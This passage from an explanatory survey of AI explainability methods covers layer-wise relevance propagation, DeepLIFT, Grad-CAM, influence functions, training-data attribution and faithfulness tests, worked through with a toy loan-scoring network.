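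Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate the effect of removing each token without a separate run for every one. They let tokens fade out gradually, which makes it possible to take gradients. The ordinary gradient gives a first estimate of each token's effect. Gradients of the gradient, taken in random directions, supply corrections, and the method then removes the few most uncertain tokens outright to measure their effects exactly. For a permitted error ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to

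√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and does not depend on the length of the prompt, although each run takes more work than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can do fundamentally better.

The guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly enough that its behaviour at the full prompt predicts what happens when a token is removed. The loan network doesn't meet this condition, because the flat area around Ada gives no information about the slope below it. Liaw and colleagues found signs that language models meet the condition, but their experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and a simple retrieval task.

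Reducing the amount of computation doesn't help when the model already knows what a passage says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and a fourth method before and after further training taught models some of the relevant facts. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the passage rankings before and after this training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because the passages still supported the answers. But if a model would have given the same answer without a passage, a score near zero correctly describes the effect of removing it. It would still be a mistake to discard the passage as irrelevant, because someone may need it to check the answer.

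## Explaining a prediction by tracing it back through the network, from 2015

Methods that change the input have to run the model again for every change. According to Samek and Müller, LIME took several minutes to explain a single prediction by GoogLeNet, an image network. Someone with access to the network's internals can avoid most of this work. Computing the score produces an activation at every neuron, and multiplying an activation by a weight gives the amount one neuron passed on to the next. Propagation methods use these numbers to work backwards from the score. They need one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

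### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The first methods of this type produced patterns rather than dividing up the score. Zeiler and Fergus introduced *deconvolution* in the same 2013 paper as their grey-square test. It sends a signal from a chosen neuron back through the network's weights, setting negative signals to zero at each layer. *Guided backpropagation*, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, also blocks the signal at every neuron that the input did not activate. It often produces sharp outlines of things like eyes or wheels.

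In the loan network, both methods send 1 back to h₁ and −1 to h₂. They discard the −1, so income and savings each get 1 for both Ada and Ben, although Ben's score is half of Ada's and he has no savings. Samek and Müller say that these methods find patterns in the input that relate to the output, but don't show how much each feature contributed. In 2018, researchers found that guided backpropagation's pictures changed little when they randomised the weights, so the patterns may not depend much on what the network has learned.

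### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide up the score itself. Their method, LRP, gives every neuron a *relevance*, R, which is its part of the score. The output's relevance is the whole score, and a *conservation* rule requires every layer to have the same total:

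f(x) = … = Σ Rⱼ = Σ Rᵢ = … = Σ R(input features)

where j runs over the neurons of one layer and i over those of the layer below.

Many divisions satisfy this rule, including one that gives all of Ada's 2 points to her income. Bach and colleagues give an example in which every feature gets the same sign as the score, so nothing could ever count against a prediction. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that different procedures can meet. The basic procedure divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what the neuron received from each neuron below it. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ connects it to neuron j, then

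zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where bⱼ is the bias. For Ada, with income 2 and savings 1, the steps are as follows:

1. The output has a relevance of 2. It received 3 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so h₁ gets 3/2 × 2 = 3 and h₂ gets −1/2 × 2 = −1.
2. h₁ received 2 from income and 1 from savings. Its relevance of 3 divides into 2 and 1.
3. h₂ received 2 from income, 1 from savings and −2 from its bias, for a total of 1. Its relevance of −1 divides into −2 for income, −1 for savings and 2 for the bias.
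4. Income gets 2 − 2 = 0, savings get 1 − 1 = 0, and the bias gets 2.

The total is still 2, but none of it has reached Ada's features. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to treat the bias: letting it keep its share, splitting that share equally among the inputs, or leaving the bias out of the division.

| Treatment of the bias | Ada's income | Ada's savings | Bias |
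|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its share | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Share divided equally between the inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left out of the division | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Ben's income gets 1 and his savings get 0 in all three versions, because h₂ is inactive for him and has no relevance to divide. The last row matches integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), since both methods divide Ada's score in proportion to the sizes of her income and savings. As with SHAP, the name "LRP" alone doesn't show which version someone has used.

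### Rules that damp noise or favour positive evidence

The basic formula is unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 100 and −99, its total is 1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 100 for one input and −99 for the other. The *ε-rule* adds a small number to the size of the total:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the two inputs get 50 and −49.5. Their sum is only 0.5, because the stabiliser has absorbed the other half of the relevance. A very large ε would absorb all of it.

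The *αβ-rule* treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

where the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only evidence in favour. All of Ada's 2 points then go through h₁, so her income gets 1.33 and her savings 0.67. These are the same values as in the last row of the table, but this rule reaches them by ignoring h₂, the neuron that limits her score. A third option, the *γ-rule*, keeps both kinds of evidence but gives extra weight to positive contributions.

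Practitioners often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule for the last layer of its networks and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers below.

Bach and colleagues also applied LRP to an older kind of image classifier without a neural network. Blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane", while the aeroplane's tail consistently counted against it. A method that showed only positive evidence would have missed the tail's effect. The classifier for cats responded to wood and plaster with a fur-like texture.

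### The Taylor-expansion justification

Dividing relevance in proportion to contributions is plausible, but it needs a justification. One comes from the *Taylor expansion*, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line. Bach and colleagues choose a *root point* x₀, a nearby input for which the classifier is exactly undecided, and write

f(x) ≈ Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), with f(x₀) = 0

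This method uses the gradient at the root point rather than at the input, so it does not matter that the score is flat around Ada. But a single straight line describes her case badly. Her score is 0.5 above the bank's threshold of 1.5, and that 0.5 is the amount to be explained. The nearest applicant exactly on the threshold has an income of 1.25 and savings of 0.25, and both gradients there are 1. Each of Ada's features therefore gets 0.75, for a total of 1.5, which is three times the correct amount.

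*Deep Taylor decomposition*, which Grégoire Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, avoids this by expanding one neuron at a time. h₂ is exactly linear wherever it is active, so the approximation has no error. The root point still has to be chosen. Shrinking Ada's income and savings in proportion until h₂ reaches zero gives the root point (1.33, 0.67), which produces the rule that leaves the bias out. The nearest root point, (1.5, 0.5), would divide h₂'s relevance equally and give Ada 1.5 for income and 0.5 for savings, the same as her Shapley values. The expansion shows the assumption behind each rule, but the choice of root point matters as much as the choice of baseline does in other methods.

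### Does LRP avoid the problems of gradients?

Samek and Müller wrote in 2019 that LRP does not rely on gradients and so avoids both *gradient shattering*, in which gradients change erratically between similar inputs, and sudden jumps in the explanation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) similarly claims that gradients can shrink or explode in deep networks, while LRP preserves the total relevance.

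The basic rule does not have this advantage. It gave Ada's features 0 and 0, which is also what she gets from *gradient times input*, a method that multiplies each feature by its gradient. The two agree for every network built from neurons like h₁ and h₂, provided that biases keep their shares and there is no stabiliser. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the score with respect to the activation aⱼ, and suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ in one layer. An active neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so in the layer below

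Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ = aᵢgᵢ

where the sums run over the active neurons. The equation holds at the output, where the gradient is 1, and therefore in every layer down to the input.

The values assigned by the basic rule can also jump after a small change in the inputs. For an applicant with income 1.3 and savings 0.6, the rule assigns 1.3 to income and 0.6 to savings. If income is 1.4 and savings are 0.7, the total passes 2 and both values drop to 0. Leaving the bias out of the division gives the second applicant 1.33 and 0.67, which avoids the jump. The 2019 claim therefore holds for some versions of LRP but not for the simplest one.

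The versions that avoid the problem have a different weakness. The bank could compute exactly the same scores with one neuron:

g = max(0, 2 − x₁ − x₂)

f = 2 − g

For Ada, g is 0 and her whole score comes from the output's bias. A rule that leaves the bias out must now divide zero by zero, although it gave 1.33 and 0.67 for the original network. The rule lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call *implementation invariance*, which requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. Gradients and integrated gradients have this property. The problem also matters for models that are not neural networks. Researchers have extended LRP to clustering and anomaly detection by first rewriting those models as networks, and the explanation may depend on how they do so.

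### DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, runs the network on the input and a baseline, and propagates the differences between the two runs. At each neuron it replaces the gradient with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. From the baseline (0, 0) to Ada's values, the input to h₂ rises by 3, from −2 to 1, and the output of h₂ rises by 1, so the ratio is 1/3. For h₁ the ratio is 1. DeepLIFT therefore attributes 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1.33 to Ada's income and 1 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.67 to her savings. The one-neuron version of the network gives the same result, but Sundararajan and colleagues found other pairs of equivalent networks for which DeepLIFT's explanations differ.

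Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues also published in 2017, goes back only part of the way. In an image network, the last convolutional layer contains many small maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the results and keeps the positive part. It then enlarges the sum to the size of the photograph, which gives a smooth heatmap for the chosen class. The maps may be only 7 or 14 squares across, so the heatmap can show that the dog mattered rather than the ball, but not which hairs or edges mattered. The loan network has no such maps, and going back only as far as h₁ and h₂ would show nothing about income or savings.

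### Concept Relevance Propagation

A heatmap can highlight a dog's head without showing whether the network responded to the fur, the ears or the shape of the muzzle. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues proposed *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP) in 2023 to connect where the network responds with what it responds to. The backward pass runs as in LRP down to a chosen layer, where the user keeps the relevance of one or a few units and sets the rest to zero before the pass continues. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the input contributed to the prediction through those units.

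If the division leaves the bias out, keeping only h₁ gives Ada 2 for income and 1 for savings, and keeping only h₂ gives −0.67 and −0.33. The two explanations add up to her ordinary values of 1.33 and 0.67, and they also show that h₁ added 3 points and h₂ took 1 away.

To find out what a unit stands for, CRP collects the examples in which the unit had the most relevance instead of those in which it was most active, because a very active unit may have little effect on the output, as with the lettering on the car. The bank's developer would find that h₂ only counts against applicants, and only when their income and savings total more than 2. In a large network, someone still has to work out what the collected examples have in common, which is difficult if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

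### Versions for transformers

Attention weights are a natural starting point for explaining a transformer's prediction because they show how strongly each position draws on every other. *Attention rollout* multiplies these weights across layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the output. But Sarpong and Commey point out that very different attention weights can lead to almost the same prediction, and rollout ignores everything outside the attention layers.

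*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to find out which attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) mattered. It stopped the backward pass at the heads. Continuing to the input requires rules for operations that older networks lacked. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: the attention weights, which are produced by a function called softmax, and the *values*, which hold the information to be moved. Normalisation layers also rescale the activations.

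*XAI for Transformers* (2022) handled these operations by treating the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation as constants. This version, CP-LRP, sends all the relevance through the values, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Achtibat and colleagues divide the relevance equally between weights and values. For softmax, with inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and output relevances rᵢ, they use

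Rᵢ = xᵢ · (rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ rⱼ)

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is gradient times input for that one layer. The relevance assigned to the inputs does not add up to the relevance of the output. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to a hidden bias, because softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

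The AttnLRP paper compared its method with others by removing parts of the input in order of relevance. The numbers in the table measure how much more the prediction was hurt by removing the most relevant parts first than by removing the least relevant first. A random order scores about 0.

| Method | Photographs, vision transformer | Film reviews, Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia text, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
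| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best throughout, but its new attention rules account for little of its lead on photographs. For photographs it also used the γ-rule, and CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same rule. Achtibat and colleagues attribute ordinary CP-LRP's poor result to noisy gradients, which is further evidence against the general form of the 2019 claim.

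The new rules made a bigger difference in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that routes each token to a few of several specialised blocks, than in Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing. On questions Mixtral had answered correctly, the most relevant token was part of the marked answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%.

AttnLRP needs at most two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text, rather than a run for every token. The second forward pass is for recomputing some activations to save memory. Even then, its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers, while perturbation methods need no extra memory. Kernel SHAP took too much computation to run on the large language models.

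The backward pass also gives a relevance for every internal neuron. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. The researchers switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets. The model then placed ice bears in "the candy store". This confirms that the neurons can steer the output, but it is weaker evidence about what produced "Arctic", because the researchers made both changes together and one of them was large.

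Arras and colleagues, who include Samek, found no single best method on a different test. They asked language models to choose between singular and plural verbs, using a dataset of 29,000 examples, and checked whether the explanation pointed to the verb's subject. ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the score, traces contributions through attention but not back through the MLP blocks. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

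| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Size of gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random | 8% | 28% | 24% |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models. The test also assumes that a model which chooses the right verb has relied on the subject, but the model may have used another noun with the same grammatical number.

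They also proved that both CP-LRP and AttnLRP can be computed as gradient times input, after small changes to the network that alter its gradients but not its outputs. This made AttnLRP about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also multiplies the input by a modified gradient. LRP for transformers is therefore better described as a way of correcting gradients than as an alternative to them.

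*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's equal division also lacks implementation invariance. For example, a network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 in different orders. If it first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. A single three-way multiplication would give each number 8. In two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

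You et al. also compared the scores with leave-one-out on BERT. For short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. For longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. They concluded that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But leave-one-out is a doubtful standard, since it gives 0 to features that can substitute for each other. In their removal test on the short reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78.

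A transformer may add a vector for each token's position to the vector for the token itself, but earlier versions of LRP also left out word order, assigning relevance only to the token. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) proved that this breaks conservation, and gave the position its own share. If a number in the combined vector is 3 and the position supplied 1 of it, the position gets a third of the relevance. They report significantly better results than AttnLRP on both text and images, and in some cases the relevance of positions alone did better than standard methods.

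Each new type of layer has so far needed its own rule. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), instead works on the record of elementary operations that software keeps for computing gradients, so it can handle different architectures without separate code for each. Choosing among the rules still requires testing. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared LRP with integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention rollout on models of cell biology, and adopted LRP as its main method. It then used the same test to choose the best combination of propagation rules for each model.

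## Explaining a model by its training examples, from 2017

If the loan score stops rising at 2 because of an accident in the records, the bank's developer wants to know which past loans caused it. Attributions and descriptions of neurons can't identify those loans because they start from the already trained network, so she has to go back to the training data.

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) uses "example-based explanation" for any explanation that consists of a case, even a counterfactual. When the case comes from real data, it may be similar to the one at hand, typical of the data, or responsible for what the model learned. These can be different cases, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose that it predicts y = wx, and that training chooses the w with the smallest squared error on three examples, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6):

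w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 = 1.64

For a new case with x = 2, the model predicts 3.29. The prediction is this high because of the training example (3, 6). Without it, w would be 1 and the prediction would be 2. The training example most similar to the new case is (2, 2), which is also the most typical because it lies closest to the other two, but it pulls the prediction down towards 2.

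### Prototypes and criticisms

A *prototype* is a real example that represents many others, unlike the artificial images that activation maximisation produces. A *criticism* is an example that the prototypes represent badly. MMD-critic, which Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2016, finds both. It first chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. It then looks for places where the two distributions still differ, using

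witness(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

and picks criticisms where this value is high. In a pilot study that *SAMOSA* (2025) describes, people classified examples most accurately after seeing both prototypes and criticisms.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to a collection of small photographs. Many of the criticisms were aeroplanes on white backgrounds, which suggests that most aeroplanes in the collection appear against the sky. A classifier trained on these photographs might therefore rely on the sky, but MMD-critic doesn't show whether it does, because here the method was applied only to the data.

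### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Answering this *leave-one-out* question directly means retraining the model once for every example. Koh and Liang instead adapted *influence functions*, a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s. It works out the effect of giving an example slightly less weight, and extends that effect in a straight line to complete removal:

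w(without z) − w ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

In this formula, w stands for all the model's weights, n is the number of training examples, and L(z) is the *loss* on example z, the error that training is meant to reduce. H, the *Hessian*, contains the second derivatives of the average loss and measures how sharply that loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the formula's result by the gradient of the loss on a new case gives the estimated effect on that case's loss.

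In the regression, with a loss of ½(y − wx)², H is 14/3 and the gradient for the third example is −45/14. The estimated change in w is therefore

1/3 × 3/14 × (−45/14) = −45/196 = −0.23

The same calculation for the other examples gives the following results.

| Example removed | Estimated change in w | True change in w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| (2, 2) | +0.18 | +0.26 |
| (3, 6) | −0.23 | −0.64 |

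The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but the largest is far too small. Each example contributes x² to the resistance, for a total of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The estimate for (3, 6) divides 45/14 by this total, but removing the example leaves a resistance of only 5, and dividing by 5 gives the true drop, 9/14. With 100 copies of each of the other two examples, those copies would supply 500 of the 509 units of resistance, and the estimate would be within 2% of the true drop.

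Koh and Liang also give a formula for estimating the effect of altering an example instead of removing it. Suppose the 6 was a typing error for 3. Correcting it lowers w to 1. This time the estimate is exact, because the correction changes only y and the resistance stays at 14.

The exact formula takes too much computation for large models. With n training examples and p weights, building and inverting H takes about np² + p³ operations. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion weights, H would have about 3 × 10²² entries. Koh and Liang avoid building H by computing only its product with one vector at a time, and each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They still need a gradient for every training example they want to score.

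Influence differs from both similarity and typicality. In one test, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. Examples that the model fits badly also tend to have more influence, since their gradients are larger. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey that uses credit customers as its example, calls the clearest cases influential and borderline cases uninfluential. This description fits prototypes better than influential examples.

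### What the estimates predict in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of weights. This holds for some simple models, and Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the effects of retraining a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small neural network, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.86, but they retrained that network from its existing weights rather than from scratch.

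Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often match retraining from scratch poorly in neural networks. Three causes explain most of the difference:

- Retraining from new starting weights can lead to a different solution.
- Practical versions of the formula add a "damping" term, which has the effect of keeping the weights close to their current values.
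- Training usually stops before the weights have settled, so retraining changes them for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing example.

The straight-line approximation, which caused the whole gap in the regression, mattered much less. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates instead describe how the existing network would change if it stopped fitting one example but kept its predictions close to the current ones. That is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it doesn't show what a newly trained model would predict.

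Training is also partly random, so the same data can produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and predicts how that particular model would have turned out with different data. It does this by calculating the derivative through every step of training. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained an image network, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing.

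MAGIC still extends a derivative in a straight line, so in the regression it would also estimate a drop of 0.23. It needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by measuring well-chosen combinations of predictions and estimating the individual results from them. The paper tests this on models of up to 92 million parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones.

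### Tracing language models to their training data

*Training-data attribution* scores each training example by its contribution to an output, much as ordinary attribution scores input features. Most versions for language models compare the gradient of a training text with the gradient of the output and replace H with something simpler. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead trains one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then ranks training texts by how much their loss changes. *Concept Influence* (2026) extends training-data attribution from single outputs to any behaviour measurable with a differentiable function.

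Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested ten methods on models that had learned invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the questions reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. BM25, a standard search formula that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did well throughout, though the invented names made its task easier.

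One cause is the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth as much as it would under the log-odds loss on the right. These may be the very tokens that state the fact. Averaging over a whole document weakens the signal further. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and look-alikes, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. When Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, it found all of them.

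Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical construction or a fact. They then checked whether influence estimates identified those sentences when only the model trained with them answered correctly. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 35% contained the fact when the models were tested on facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the highest-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France.

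Which training texts appear influential also depends heavily on the method used to find them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little about which texts mattered, and how much they agreed depended on the task. A report that names influential texts therefore needs to name the method too.

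### Texts that influence an answer and texts that contain it

As with passages in a prompt, the training texts that led to an answer may not be the ones that support it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured both influence and support for a model with 8 billion parameters. They searched all 365 million passages of its training data using BM25 and their own gradient method, TrackStar. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the answer's probability.

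| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

This test of influence favours TrackStar, because a single training step follows the same kind of gradient that TrackStar compares. Even so, the examples show how a passage can influence an answer without containing evidence for it. When the model gave Dutch as the native language of a person with a Dutch name, the top-ranked passage stated only that the person was born in Amsterdam. When it wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one influential text contained several variations of "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". TrackStar found supporting passages more easily as models grew and trained for longer.

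Other tools look for matching text instead of estimating influence. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built for the openly available OLMo models, finds word-for-word matches in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. It uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can find a phrase without scanning the whole collection. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the training documents that contain them, within 4.5 seconds on average. A user who reads in an answer that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a training document with the same words and check its source. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

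Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that if someone had renamed the variables in a longer piece of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name breaks the match. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity instead, showing users of a music generator the training songs most like its output. The 26 people who tried it were very positive, but the researchers staged some of what participants saw. A similar song also need not have influenced the output.

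### Repairing data and asking where an output came from

Influence estimates are most useful to people who can inspect and correct the training data. Koh and Liang gave 10% of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label. They then estimated how much the model's loss on each email would rise if that email were left out of training, and ranked the emails by that estimate. Reviewing the emails in that order corrected the labels with fewer checks than starting with the highest losses or choosing at random.

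In another test, they removed 20 of the 24 children from a hospital dataset, leaving three who had been readmitted and one who had not. The model then made many mistakes about children. The cause wasn't obvious from its weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

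Finding the records may not reveal what went wrong with them. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) traces influential records back through the steps that prepared the data. At the bank, this might lead the developer to a program that had capped all large incomes at the same value.

Some artists and writers want to know whether a model used their work. In *When AI art has no author*, Gordon (2026) describes an image generator that MIT researchers built from many parts, each trained on a different portion of the data. Switching off every part trained on a particular image shows what the generator would produce without it. With enough training data, the researchers could often remove all of one artist's images without changing a given result. They argue that an image can't be responsible for a result if removing it changes nothing.

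That conclusion goes too far if other images can replace the artist's, because removing one artist's images then understates their effect. Occlusion has the same problem with features that can substitute for each other. Any one artist's work may be replaceable even if the whole collection is not. In small datasets, even one image can matter. By making an invisible change to one of 1,800 training images at a time, Koh and Liang could reverse the prediction for 57% of the test images they targeted.

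Outsiders usually can't run such tests because they don't have the data. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Ben would have the same difficulty contesting the bank's refusal. If the bank told him that one past borrower's default had lowered his score the most, he couldn't check the record, which would probably contain someone else's private information. He also wouldn't learn how the bank had used his own data, which the EU court requires it to explain, or what he could change to get the loan. The information could help him if the record were wrong, but he would then need to know whether a network trained on the corrected data would approve him, and only the bank could find that out.

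## Tests of whether explanations are true of the model, from 2018

Methods that all worked as designed have given Ada's income scores of 0, 1, 1.33 and 1.5. Readers can compare these scores with the loan network's formula, min(2, x₁ + x₂). A large network has no such formula, so researchers have to test indirectly for *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

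### Why a plausible heatmap proves nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like those of some explanation methods and could highlight the features a viewer would expect a classifier to use. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though an edge detector would highlight the same outline without using the network.

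### Removal, location, toy tasks and axioms

Innani and colleagues list six groups of criteria for judging explanations: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, axioms and randomisation. A false explanation can do well on robustness, which measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and on complexity, which measures how easy an explanation is to read.

The usual test of faithfulness removes features in order of their scores and records how far the model's output falls. A common summary is the *area over the perturbation curve*:

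AOPC = (1/K) Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

where xₖ is the input without its k highest-scoring features and K is the number of steps. If "removed" means zero, removing Ada's income and then her savings takes her score from 2 to 1 to 0, so the AOPC is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Removing her savings first gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The test rightly favours attributions that put income first, but it looks only at the order. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all get 1.5, although they give her different scores.

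The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. If we replace Ada's income and savings with a typical applicant's values, both 1, her score never changes and every explanation gets 0. A grey patch on a photograph may lower the score because the network was not trained on such pictures, rather than because the patch hides something important. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) use removal tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* but acknowledge that different replacements give different measurements.

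Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a variant in 2018 that avoids the unfamiliar pictures. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the tester as deleting the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and training a new classifier on the rest. If those pixels mattered, the new classifier should do much worse. But the new classifier is a different model, so it may rely on different inputs. For example, if income and savings always rose together, a network retrained without income could do just as well by using savings, even if the original had relied on income alone.

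Location tests compare a heatmap with an area that a person has marked. Some check whether the hottest point lies inside that area, and others measure the overlap. For the network that recognised horses by a watermark, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the watermark would fail such a test, while one that wrongly highlighted the horse would pass. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* encountered this problem with 384 X-rays that showed tumours. Heatmaps for the most accurate network met the study's threshold for overlap with the tumour only about 24% of the time, compared with 78% to 87% for the other two networks. Either the heatmaps were wrong or the most accurate network was using something outside the tumour. The study cautions that overlap doesn't establish faithfulness.

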